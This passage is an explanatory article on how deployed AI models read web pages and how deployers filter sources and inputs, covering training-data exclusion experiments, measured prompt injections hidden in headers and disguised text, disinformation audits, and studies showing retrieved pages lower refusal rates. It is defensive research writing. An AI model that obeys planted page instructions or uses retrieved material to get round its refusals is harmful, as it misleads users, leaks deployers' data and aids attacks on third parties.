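# Limiting what AI models read on the web: blocking sources and filtering inputs at deployment

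## How a deployed model comes to read a web page

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a large collection of text that their developers gather in advance. The collection ends at a date called the training cutoff, and the model learns nothing from training about later events. Developers then deploy the model, meaning they put it to work answering requests. A deployed model asked about last week's election has only older text to draw on and may give a fluent but wrong answer.

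Retraining a model is slow and expensive, so developers give deployed models a way to look things up. In live reading, a model takes in web pages or retrieved documents while it works on a request. It can search the web, open a page and use the contents in its answer. This makes answers more current, but it also means that a page developers removed from the training data can still reach the model through a search. A deployer, the company or person who puts a model to use, may want to block pages that contain false claims, instructions that an attacker has planted for models to follow, or answers to a test the model is taking.

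A model can search the web without being asked to. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, explains that Claude usually searches for recent events, current prices and scores, and details about people, organisations or products that may have changed. Claude normally answers without searching when a request involves established facts, mathematics or creative writing. Deployers can make the model search more or less often through the system prompt, the standing instructions they write for it, and they can cap the number of searches. In some products, the model does not decide whether to search. OpenAI's *Web search* describes two programming interfaces, and in the older one the model retrieves web material before every reply.

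### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant how much the government will pay towards a heat pump this year. The amount changes from year to year, so the model writes a search query such as "heat pump grant amount 2026". The model has no internet connection of its own, so it outputs the query in an agreed format, and the software around it runs the search and returns the results. A deployer who wants to limit what the model reads has to do so in this software.

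The search tool returns a list of links with short extracts. Here the list might include a ministry's page, an installer's blog and a forum thread where someone misremembers the figure. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every result goes into the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output. The context also includes the user's question, the system prompt and the conversation so far. The extract from the forum thread can therefore affect the answer even if the model never opens the thread, and a deployer who logs only the pages the model opened will miss this exposure. Extracts are not always short. OpenAI lets deployers choose whether the model receives a low, medium or high amount of search material, but doesn't give an exact length for any of these settings.

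If the extracts are not enough, the model can call a fetch tool, which takes one address and returns the page's text. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a research paper PDF at about 125,000. The tool sometimes returns a stored copy that differs from the current page, so a deployer who wants to check a page should check the text the tool returned instead of visiting the address separately.

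With this material in its context, the model answers or searches again. Anthropic says a model typically runs one to three searches to find a single fact, and ten or more to compare several things. The answer usually includes citations, but OpenAI notes that a model often consults more web addresses than it cites. The heat pump answer, for example, might cite only the ministry. If the assistant has other tools, it may finish by taking an action, such as filling in the grant application.

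The text of a web page stays in the model's context after the model answers. Anthropic counts search results as input in later turns of the conversation too, so a page the model read for the user's first question can still be in the context at the fifth.

### Four set-ups for live reading

The heat pump example shows a search assistant, the most familiar arrangement. The model chooses the query, a search engine ranks the pages, and the model picks which to open. Nobody on the deployer's side sees the pages before the model reads them.

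Many companies instead connect a model to a fixed document store, such as a collection of product manuals or case files. Software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's context. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can read only what someone has loaded, so the operator can screen the whole store once, before any user arrives. This advantage shrinks if the operator fills the store with pages copied from the open web without checking them. OpenAI offers an option in between, a setting that restricts its search tool to cached or indexed results. The model then reads stored copies, but OpenAI, not the deployer, maintains the index.

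Users can also paste a link into the conversation and ask for a summary. The fetch tool then goes straight to that address without a search, so a filter that inspects only search results does not check the page. Anthropic limits its fetch tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, to reduce the risk of data theft. A model that could make up addresses could write a user's private details into one and so send them to a stranger's server. The rule admits addresses from the user's prompts, earlier search results and fetched pages. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about such attacks, had hoped on first reading that it would admit only those from the user's prompts. Because it also admits addresses from fetched pages, a link on a page that the user trusts can take the model to a page that nobody has vetted.

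The last arrangement is an agent that operates a browser. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives the example of Gemini or Claude operating Chrome. The model receives the page as text or as a picture of the screen, and its outputs become clicks, scrolling and typing. Unlike Anthropic's fetch tool, a browser runs the scripts that assemble many modern pages, so the agent can read pages that the tool cannot. The agent may also reach a page by clicking a link, a pop-up or an advertisement, without using search results at all. A rule about permitted sites has to be enforced in the browser or the network connection to cover all these routes. The stakes can also be higher, because an agent often works inside accounts the user has already logged in to.

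### Where a filter can sit

Deployers have two basic tools, source filters and content filters. A source filter is a rule that allows or blocks a page based on its address, owner, category or date. It doesn't need the page's contents, so it can act before anything is downloaded. A content filter is a program that inspects a page's text before the model reads it and allows the text, removes parts of it or blocks the whole page.

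Most source filters are lists. A blocklist refuses the sources it names and admits all others, while an allowlist admits only the sources it names. Google Cloud's *Web search* offers deployers both as settings, as do Anthropic and OpenAI. A new site that nobody has assessed will get through a blocklist but not an allowlist.

A request offers four points at which to intervene.

| Point | What a filter can inspect | What can still go wrong |
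|---|---|---|
| Query | The words of the search, before any result comes back | A harmless query brings up an unwanted page |
| Result list | The address, title, date and extract of each result | The model reaches the page by another route, such as a pasted link |
| Fetched text | The text of the page, before it enters the context | The filter misjudges the text, or cannot read part of it, such as words inside an image |
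| Output | The answer or the proposed action | The model has already read the page, and its influence may be hard to spot |

Only the middle two points deal with a page before the model reads it. A deployer who filters the result list has to remove the extract along with the link. A check on the output is still useful as a backup because it can stop a harmful action.

Existing products combine several of these points. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), one developer's inspection of Anthropic's programming assistant, traced what happens when the assistant fetches a page. The software first sends the domain name to an Anthropic server, which approves or refuses the fetch. The developer infers that the server holds a list of malicious domains. After the fetch, the tool returns only an answer to a question about the page, so the assistant receives far less of the original text. The program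 that writes the answer still reads the page, however, so a misleading page can produce a misleading answer.

Anthropic has also built *dynamic filtering*, in which the model writes and runs a short program to remove irrelevant text from search results before they enter its context. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of the model Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts that are deliberately hard to locate online. Averaged across two models and two tests, including BrowseComp, filtering reduced input tokens by 24%. These are the company's own measurements, and the filter selects for relevance, so a page that is on topic but false would pass. The results show that withholding text from a model need not make its answers worse, at least when the text is irrelevant.

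A deployer's control over this process depends on who runs the tools. With Anthropic's hosted search, Anthropic's servers run the search and pass the results directly to the model. The deployer receives the address, title and age of each result, but the text is encrypted, apart from cited passages of up to 150 characters. The deployer can set domain lists but cannot put its own content filter between the search and the model, or later review everything the model read. Deployers who need that control have to supply their own search and fetch tools.

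Two numbers describe how well any of these filters works. The false positive rate is the share of harmless pages that the filter wrongly refuses, and the miss rate is the share of unwanted pages that it lets through:

- false positive rate = harmless pages refused ÷ all harmless pages
- miss rate = unwanted pages admitted ÷ all unwanted pages

In an invented example, a filter checks 1,000 pages, of which 50 are unwanted. It refuses 40 of the unwanted pages and 19 of the 950 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, and its false positive rate is 19 ÷ 950, or 2%. Even with this low false positive rate, 19 of the filter's 59 refusals, almost a third, are of harmless pages. This happens whenever unwanted pages are rare, as they are in most ordinary browsing. A stricter setting of the same filter usually misses fewer unwanted pages but refuses more harmless ones.

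### Sites that refuse AI visitors

Website owners also turn AI programs away, mainly to protect their readership and income. The traditional method is robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which parts of a site to avoid. Compliance is voluntary, as Cloudflare points out, so the file blocks nothing by itself. Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of web domains by its own count, can enforce a refusal by blocking the visitor. On 1 July 2026 it introduced separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents, a category that includes browser agents and the fetch tools of chat assistants. On 15 September it added a setting that lets a site refuse AI training and still appear in search results, and it revised its recommended settings for new sites. It now recommends that new sites with advertising admit search crawlers, disallow training and block agents on the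 pages with ads, and that all other new sites allow all three. (Its July plan had been stricter, with agents blocked by default on the ad pages of every new domain.) Existing sites that had used Cloudflare's older switch against AI bots get the same block on agents, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. These measures don't protect the model, because they take no account of whether a page is false or hostile, and anyone who plants a page to deceive models will leave it open to them. They do change what a model can read, since an assistant that finds a newspaper's ad-funded pages closed may turn to a weaker source that is open. An extract from a closed page may still reach the model through its search tool, because search crawlers can still index the page.

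## Why excluding pages from training does not cover live reading

The filters described so far act when a model is about to read a page. Training exclusion happens months earlier, when a developer removes chosen documents from the training data. This affects the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learns in training. An excluded document can still appear in the model's context, which training exclusion does not affect.

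Developers use training exclusion mainly to keep dangerous technical knowledge out of their models. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered the training data of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for harmful content, with particular attention to biosecurity. Stella Biderman, of the research group EleutherAI, complained to Fortune that AI companies disclose almost nothing about how they train their models. The most detailed public evidence comes from an experiment she helped run.

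### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch to test whether removing documents about a subject from the training data would permanently keep that subject out of a model. The researchers came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and revised the paper in February 2026. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their data, so the team could attribute any difference in results to the filter.

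The researchers chose biology as the test subject and measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark. Its questions cover material related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, so the researchers could publish their methods and models.

The filter had two stages. In the keyword stage, a language model extracted about 6,000 terms from 24,453 documents, and a simple program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. In the classifier stage, a small model judged each flagged document by its meaning, so that harmless biology articles could stay in the training data. The two stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

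The strong filter used only the keyword stage and removed every document it flagged. It removed 8.42% of documents in pretraining, the main phase of training, and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. The weak filter added the classifier in the final phase only, where it removed 4.96%. The strong filter missed fewer unwanted documents but discarded more harmless ones. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, it lowered the WMDP-Bio score slightly more than the weak filter did. It also slightly reduced scores on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge.

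Both filters lowered WMDP-Bio scores to near the level of random guessing, with little or no loss on unrelated tests. Raw scores on this benchmark can be misleading because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on a smaller collection of text. They used 305 million tokens from the kind of papers the filter was meant to remove. After 10,000 steps, or updates to the model's weights, the filtered models' scores had risen but were still below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

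O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps would stop a determined attacker. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to do that could train for longer. They expect the shortage of suitable text to be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The team also had a model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the false versions into the training data, but found no convincing benefit over removal alone. Fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the benchmark scores instead of lowering them.

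O'Brien and colleagues suspect that excluding pages from training works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour.

### When the answer is in the context

The same paper reports what happens when a model can read about the subject that was filtered out of its training data. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP-Bio papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model then took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in its context.

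The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to answer from memory (closed-book), but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given the relevant text (open-book). Filtering had kept facts out of the weights, but the models could still read a technical paragraph and pick out an answer. Models learn this skill from all kinds of text, so no developer could filter it out and still have a useful model.

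The open-book test was easier for the models than using a real search tool. EleutherAI likens it to a retrieval system that always finds the right passage, with no noise or contradiction, whereas a model with a real search tool has to think of a good query and choose among the results. But the test also understated the risk, because the models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions or use tools. It shows that filtered models can use what they read, but it doesn't measure how much they could achieve with a browser.

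Another safeguard, circuit breaking, held up much better. After the main training, developers add small sets of extra weights at several layers of the model and train them on two kinds of text. With harmless text, the extra weights learn to leave the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text) unchanged. With text on the unwanted subject, they learn to push the activations in an unrelated direction, so that later layers can't use them. This disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from, so an abstract in the context triggers it just as a question does. The model would also become equally poor at reading such material for legitimate users.

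Training exclusion holds up well under fine-tuning, but a small amount of fine-tuning undid circuit breaking, even when the researchers used encyclopedia text unrelated to the subject. They therefore combined the two safeguards, with the results below.

| Safeguard | Question alone | After fine-tuning on the subject | Abstract in the context | Fine-tuning and abstract together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
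| Training exclusion | Low score | Still below the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps | Close to the unfiltered model | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Low score | Soon back to the unfiltered model's level | Low score | Fails |
| Both | Low score | Much like exclusion alone | Low score | Fails |

An attacker who fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract got past every defence in the study. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can do both. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can refuse to fine-tune a model on dangerous text, which leaves the attacker with only the abstract. Such a company could also use the open-book result by giving trusted users a restricted document store on the excluded subject.

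### Other ways to keep knowledge out of the weights

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models on what remained. They report a 33% relative reduction in performance on WMDP questions. The calculation counts only the part of the score above guessing, which on four options is 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%:

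(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The drop was 2.9 percentage points, from a score not far above chance. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss. The team didn't test live reading, and left to future work how much of the lost capability an attacker could recover through fine-tuning or by putting material in the prompt.

A large model prompted to spot harmful text did best on artificial test documents, but it failed when the researchers added it as a second check on the real training data. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. The researchers suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

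A filter can also work on smaller units than documents. An article about farming may contain one paragraph of medical advice, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, marked individual tokens instead. In one version the model read the marked tokens during training but did not learn to predict them, and in another a placeholder replaced them. The experiment used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With placeholders, that model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

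Rathi and Radford did not test live reading either, but they write that a sufficiently capable model might get around their method by learning a missing skill from a few examples that a search tool supplies. Some of their results suggest a partial remedy, which is that a developer might be able to train a model to decline pages on an excluded subject. The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model. After training to refuse medical questions, the placeholder version refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. However, the experiment did not test whether the models could decline pages, and the refusals would be coarse because the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

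Both kinds of filtering produce a model with a single, fixed gap in its knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the gap adjustable. The method adds groups of extra neurons, called modules, to every layer of the model and assigns each module a subject. During training, virology text updates only the virology module, while the general weights stay frozen. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from that text. With four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

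Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that none of the company's production models uses the method. The tests measured next-token prediction, not task performance, so they don't show what a model with its virology module deleted could do with a virology page. But the general weights remain, and the *Deep Ignorance* result is a reason to expect that the model could read the page and use it.

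Other work aims to make excluded knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and periodically trained them to do worse on the unwanted subject, again medicine. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained only on filtered data. This is a much stronger defense against retraining than filtering alone, but a user who pastes in a page doesn't need to retrain the model.

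Developers have begun to exclude material from the training data of very large models. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, and said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* gives the company's own figures, which nobody has independently verified. The restricted model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version, but it still beat Moonshot's previous model. Its context holds a million tokens, or about 400 web pages at Anthropic's average of 2,500 tokens each, so a user can give it a lot to read about whatever Moonshot left out.

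### Pages written after training

Even a perfect training filter covers only the documents in a fixed collection. If the collection ends in January and someone publishes a dangerous document in March, the developer could not have excluded it, but a model with a search tool can read it the same day. Training a new model on newer data doesn't solve the problem, because more pages appear while the training runs. The filter also misses material that was never in the collection, such as a company's internal files or a document that a user uploads.

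Models search mostly for recent information, so much of what they read live is too new to have been covered by exclusions from training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, lists online retrieval as one reason training alone can't guarantee that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

Training exclusion is also unsuited to some unwanted pages. A planted instruction works because the model follows text in its context, whether or not it saw anything similar in training. A false report about yesterday's election result can mislead a model however carefully its developer chose the training data. Retrieved text can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

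### Whether exclusion is still worth doing

Some critics argue that excluding dangerous pages from training is redundant. Even if exclusion worked perfectly and left the model otherwise unharmed, the model could still find the dangerous material with a search tool and reason about it. To prevent that, the developer needs a model that declines to use such material, or a monitor that checks requests and answers. Either safeguard would also stop a model that had the knowledge in its weights. Once the safeguard is good enough to cover browsing, the critics say, exclusion has only drawbacks. It could do serious damage to the model's general knowledge, because some dangerous capabilities may, as Anthropic concedes, be too entangled with that knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

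A check on the model's answers covers both what the model remembers from training and what it reads live, since a harmful answer looks much the same either way. A filter on incoming pages covers only live reading, so blocking a page achieves little if the model can recite its contents from memory. A deployer who relies on page filters therefore still has a use for excluding pages from training, although exclusion also achieves little if the model can fetch the page.

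The argument also assumes a safeguard that rarely fails. Rathi and Radford point out that attackers still find easy ways past companies' current monitors, and they favour several layers of defence. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful answers, and exclusion leaves the model unable to give a useful harmful answer nine times out of ten. If the two failures are unrelated, only 0.5% of attempts succeed. With a search tool, the model may make up for most of what it lacks, which would push the figure back towards 5%. Rathi and Radford think exclusion could still help the monitor, because a model without the knowledge has to work through the subject at length in its written reasoning, which gives the monitor more text to inspect. They expect this effect but did not measure it.

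Open-weight models are the clearest exception to the redundancy argument. A user who downloads the weights can run them without any monitor or page filter, so only safeguards in the weights remain. Excluding pages from training is therefore worth doing for these models, but it doesn't make a release safe, because the same user can attach a search tool or fine-tune the model. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, now considers training-data filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture" of it. He wants methods that stop a model from learning a dangerous subject and also from reasoning about it in context, and he thinks the science for this does not yet exist.

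Defenders of exclusion can also argue that looking up a fact is different from having expertise. Each open-book question needed one fact from one paragraph, but a long technical project needs someone who can tell which question to ask next and which source to distrust. EleutherAI notes that the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one even when given the abstract, perhaps because the best answers draw on both weights and context. The difference was starker when Rathi and Radford's models wrote free-form answers without any page to read. The filtered models used medical terms but almost always incorrectly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

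Those models were tiny by current standards. A model thousands of times larger that can hold hundreds of pages in its context might piece together much of the missing background. None of these experiments tested a filtered model with a browser and a long task, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain.

O'Brien and colleagues remarked in a footnote that a person could use the same search tool directly. If a dangerous page is easy to find, a model that reads it live and repeats it adds little danger, because the person could have found it anyway. This is a good argument about chatbots that answer single questions, and a reason not to treat every retrievable fact as a new threat.

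O'Brien has since taken the remark back, saying he was thinking too much of the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to program, yet he reports "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. Someone with access to all the right pages may still lack the time or skill to act on them, and an agent can supply both. His evidence is one researcher's experience with ordinary programming, so it doesn't measure the added danger in biology or any other field. It does show why people's access to the same pages isn't enough to rule out added danger when a model can also do the work.

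The footnote also applies only to users who want the dangerous information. Someone who asks about a heat pump grant and gets a wrong figure from a misleading page wasn't looking for that page, and being able to search the web themselves does not protect them.

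## What a page can do to the model that reads it

A page that gives the wrong figure for a heat pump grant harms the user who asked about the grant. Other pages can harm people who have never used the assistant, or let a stranger take control of it. No single filter stops all of these pages, so a deployer has to decide which ones matter before choosing a filter. The risks fall into five kinds, which differ in whom they harm and in whether the page's address shows any sign of danger.

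| Exposure | Who bears the harm | Does the address predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous technical knowledge | People the user could go on to attack | Partly, but reputable sites carry some of it |
| Planted instructions | The user or the deployer | Weakly, since anyone can post them on a respectable site |
| False or manipulated claims | The user, and anyone the claim is about | Well for sites that exist to spread falsehoods, poorly for the rest |
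| Answers to tests | Anyone who relies on the model's score | Often, once the tester knows where copies are |
| Relevant pages that weaken refusals | People harmed by whatever the model then helps with | No |

Which risks matter most depends on what the model is used for. An assistant that answers questions about grants is unlikely to come across weapons research, but a false figure or a planted instruction could cost its users money, especially if it also submits their applications. Leaked test answers are a bigger concern for a laboratory that measures what a model can do. Some developers may also want to stop their models from reading certain text about AI systems and their oversight.

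### Hazardous technical knowledge

When a model passes on dangerous instructions from a web page, the people at risk are usually third parties, and the user may have wanted the page. *Deep Ignorance* showed in open-book tests that a model can use such a page even if its developer removed the subject from the training data.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, had a program search Google, DuckDuckGo and Yandex for pages relevant to each of 320 harmful requests from a public test set. A language model rated every page from 1 (argues or warns against the behaviour) to 5 (supplies what the request asks for). The program found a page rated 5 for 296 of the requests, or 92.5%. A quarter of the requests were for copyrighted text, so this figure overstates the amount of dangerous material. Even so, ordinary search engines lead to much of what a well-behaved model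 would refuse to write.

A site's reputation is a poor guide to a page's rating. Among pages on one old and well-known flaw in the Linux operating system, a Wikipedia article scored 2, a security notice from the software company Red Hat 3, a University of Toronto course page 4 and an interactive coding tutorial 5. A deployer can block a site devoted to a hazardous subject by its address, but blocking the course page means blocking part of a university's website.

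### Planted instructions

Security researchers call an instruction planted in a page a prompt injection. It can work because nothing in the model's context reliably separates the developer's and user's words from the page's. An assistant that follows the instruction may falsify a summary, leak private data or take an action the user didn't ask for. This can harm the deployer as well as the user, since customer-support agents, for example, often have access to customer records and internal systems.

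Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common these texts are on the public web. They searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They checked every page for 3,963 telltale phrases that they had compiled from earlier research and incident reports, most of them variations on an order to ignore previous instructions.

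The search produced 27,860 matches, many of them in articles and tutorials about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches and judged them together. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. Fewer than half of the matches were real injections, so a filter that refused pages based on these phrases alone would block a lot of harmless writing about security.

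Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one aim. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI visitors, usually by ordering them to produce random numbers or nonsense. 4,093 were meant to stop the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 to reveal that a visitor was an AI, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. A further aim, found in 1,521 injections, was to promote a product, source or person. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Many of the people planting these texts are therefore website owners who object to automated copying, but an assistant fetching a page for an ordinary reader can encounter the same text.

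About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor, so opening a page in a browser is a poor way to check for them. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of the page. Others were in comments in the page's code, or in text that the owner had shrunk, covered or coloured to match the background. A fetch tool that returns only the text of a page drops the headers and comments. It may keep the disguised text, but it discards the formatting that would suggest someone meant to hide it.

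Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections. Each model received each page in four forms, making 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% with the complete raw response from the server. However, about a quarter of the raw-response runs failed because the input was too long for some models. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8%, while commercial models with private weights followed the injection in 0.6% of runs across all four forms. In six runs, the model flagged the injection but still followed it.

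Combining the two results gives a very rough estimate. If one page in 124,000 carries an injection and a model obeys 3.9% of them, a model reading pages at random would obey one about every three million pages. The estimate is little help in judging the risk of a deliberate attack, because an attacker can build a page for a particular model to find. An agent that reads job adverts is also at greater risk than one that reads encyclopedias.

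The count is also a minimum, because it leaves out most injections in other languages, any inside images, and any that a site shows only to AI visitors. It may be out of date, since Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

A page's address is some guide to whether it contains an injection. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common on sites ranked below 100,000th. But rates were higher on job boards, shops and web hosts, including some popular ones, partly because outsiders can post there. In the Common Crawl data, people posting material such as job adverts on someone else's platform planted 17.6% of the injections, and users writing comments planted 1.8%.

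A blocklist of the 285 hosts would have stopped every injection the researchers found in Common Crawl. Of the pages for which the Internet Archive held a copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already carried an injection then. But about a third of the injections in the main HTML of pages were gone when the researchers checked again in January 2026, so a list of known hosts needs regular revision.

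### False claims and leaked answers

A false claim on a page can mislead a model even if the page has no hidden text. The model treats the page as evidence and repeats the claim, which misleads the user and may damage the person or company the claim is about.

The best-known audit concerns the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish one another's stories. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard worded its questions as three types of user might: an innocent user, someone who assumes the claim is true, and someone trying to produce propaganda. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary users see such claims.

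Later that year Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues published a reply in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put their own questions to four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful. Most of these references came in answers about obscure claims that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that such gaps in coverage, often called data voids, explain the problem better than a successful campaign to manipulate chatbots does.

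The two audits used different questions, so comparing their rates can't show which explanation is right. Both explanations are compatible with blocking the network, since its sites exist to spread these stories and their addresses predict the harm well. But if gaps in coverage are the main cause, blocking removes the false page without supplying a true one. The model then needs to tell the user that it found no reliable source.

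Blocking sites by address works less well against people who manipulate claims for commercial or personal gain. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found included 502 instructions to give a positive review and 48 attempts to get a job candidate past automated screening. On one host, 540 pages carried an instruction to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to trust no other. A seller who plants such text may run an otherwise normal shop, which a blocklist of propaganda sites won't include.

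Pages with leaked test answers are a different problem, because they may be accurate and well-meant. If a model finds the questions or answers on the web during a test, its score overstates its ability and misleads anyone who uses the score to choose or approve a model. A filter for dangerous text won't block these pages, but testers can often work out where copies of the test are posted, so a page's address is a more useful guide to what to block.

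### Relevant pages that weaken refusals

Nawal and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to write an encyclopedia passage presenting a false claim about the war in Ukraine as true. The model refused when it had only the request. When it also had an article from a fact-checking site debunking the claim, it wrote the passage and added citations that didn't appear in the article. No attacker had tampered with the page, and any sensible source filter would have admitted it.

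Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that models refuse fewer harmful requests once they can look things up. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. They compared five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia search, and with open-web search, for which they built two versions of the agent on different software.

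The table gives refusal rates for two of the models, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-3B and OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o-mini, on two public sets of harmful requests.

| Model and requests | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web, first agent | Open web, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, first set | 96% | 68% | 55% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, second set | 90% | 62% | 67% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, first set | 96% | 85% | 89% | 85% |
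| GPT-4o-mini, second set | 75% | 68% | 57% | 63% |

The models refused less often with Wikipedia than with no retrieval, so an allowlist containing only Wikipedia would not have prevented the drop in refusals. The open web was sometimes worse than Wikipedia and sometimes better, and many of the differences are within the margins of error, which reach 12 percentage points for Qwen. These figures therefore don't show the consistent decline with broader access that Yu and colleagues describe.

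Retrieval also made the models more useful. On a five-point scale, the quality of Llama 3.2's answers rose from 2.15 to 2.95 on questions about Wikipedia material. On questions about the wider web, it rose from 3.30 to 3.59 with one agent and 3.68 with the other. A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean a more harmful answer. GPT-4o-mini's safety score on the first set, where 5 is best, fell only from 4.93 to 4.76 with Wikipedia. The effect on stereotypes was larger. Qwen's score on a social bias test, again out of 5, fell from 4.40 without retrieval to 3.32 with Wikipedia and 2.94 with one of the web agents.

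The amount of text made little difference. With Llama 3.2, a single Wikipedia document lowered refusals on all four of the study's tests, two for harm and two for bias. Four rounds of searching, with ten documents each, lowered them only slightly more. A search method that found the right documents about three times as often didn't bring refusals back to their original level. Reminders to consider ethics before searching and again before answering helped in part. With Wikipedia, they raised Qwen's refusal rate on the first set from 68% to 84%, still short of 96%. On 250 harmless requests, web access didn't significantly change the safety of the answers.

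These results can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the agent around it. Yu and colleagues suspect that an agent's instructions to search, read and summarise push the model towards completing the task instead of judging whether it should. A test of this would have to keep the page the same and change only how it reaches the model.

### Separating the page from the tool call

In an experiment called AgentREVEAL, Nawal and colleagues paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages. Each request had up to five pages, one for each point on a scale from warning to helpful. They tested eight open-weight models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, and saved a copy of every page so that each model read the same text each time. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1, a full refusal, to 5, full compliance.

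| Condition | What happens | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The model receives the request and no page | 1.80 |
| Inline | The prompt contains the page's text as well as the request | 2.47 |
| Agent | One message gives the request and an address, and the model fetches the page before answering | 2.66 |
| DEFER | The first message asks only for the page, and the request follows in a second message | 2.44 |

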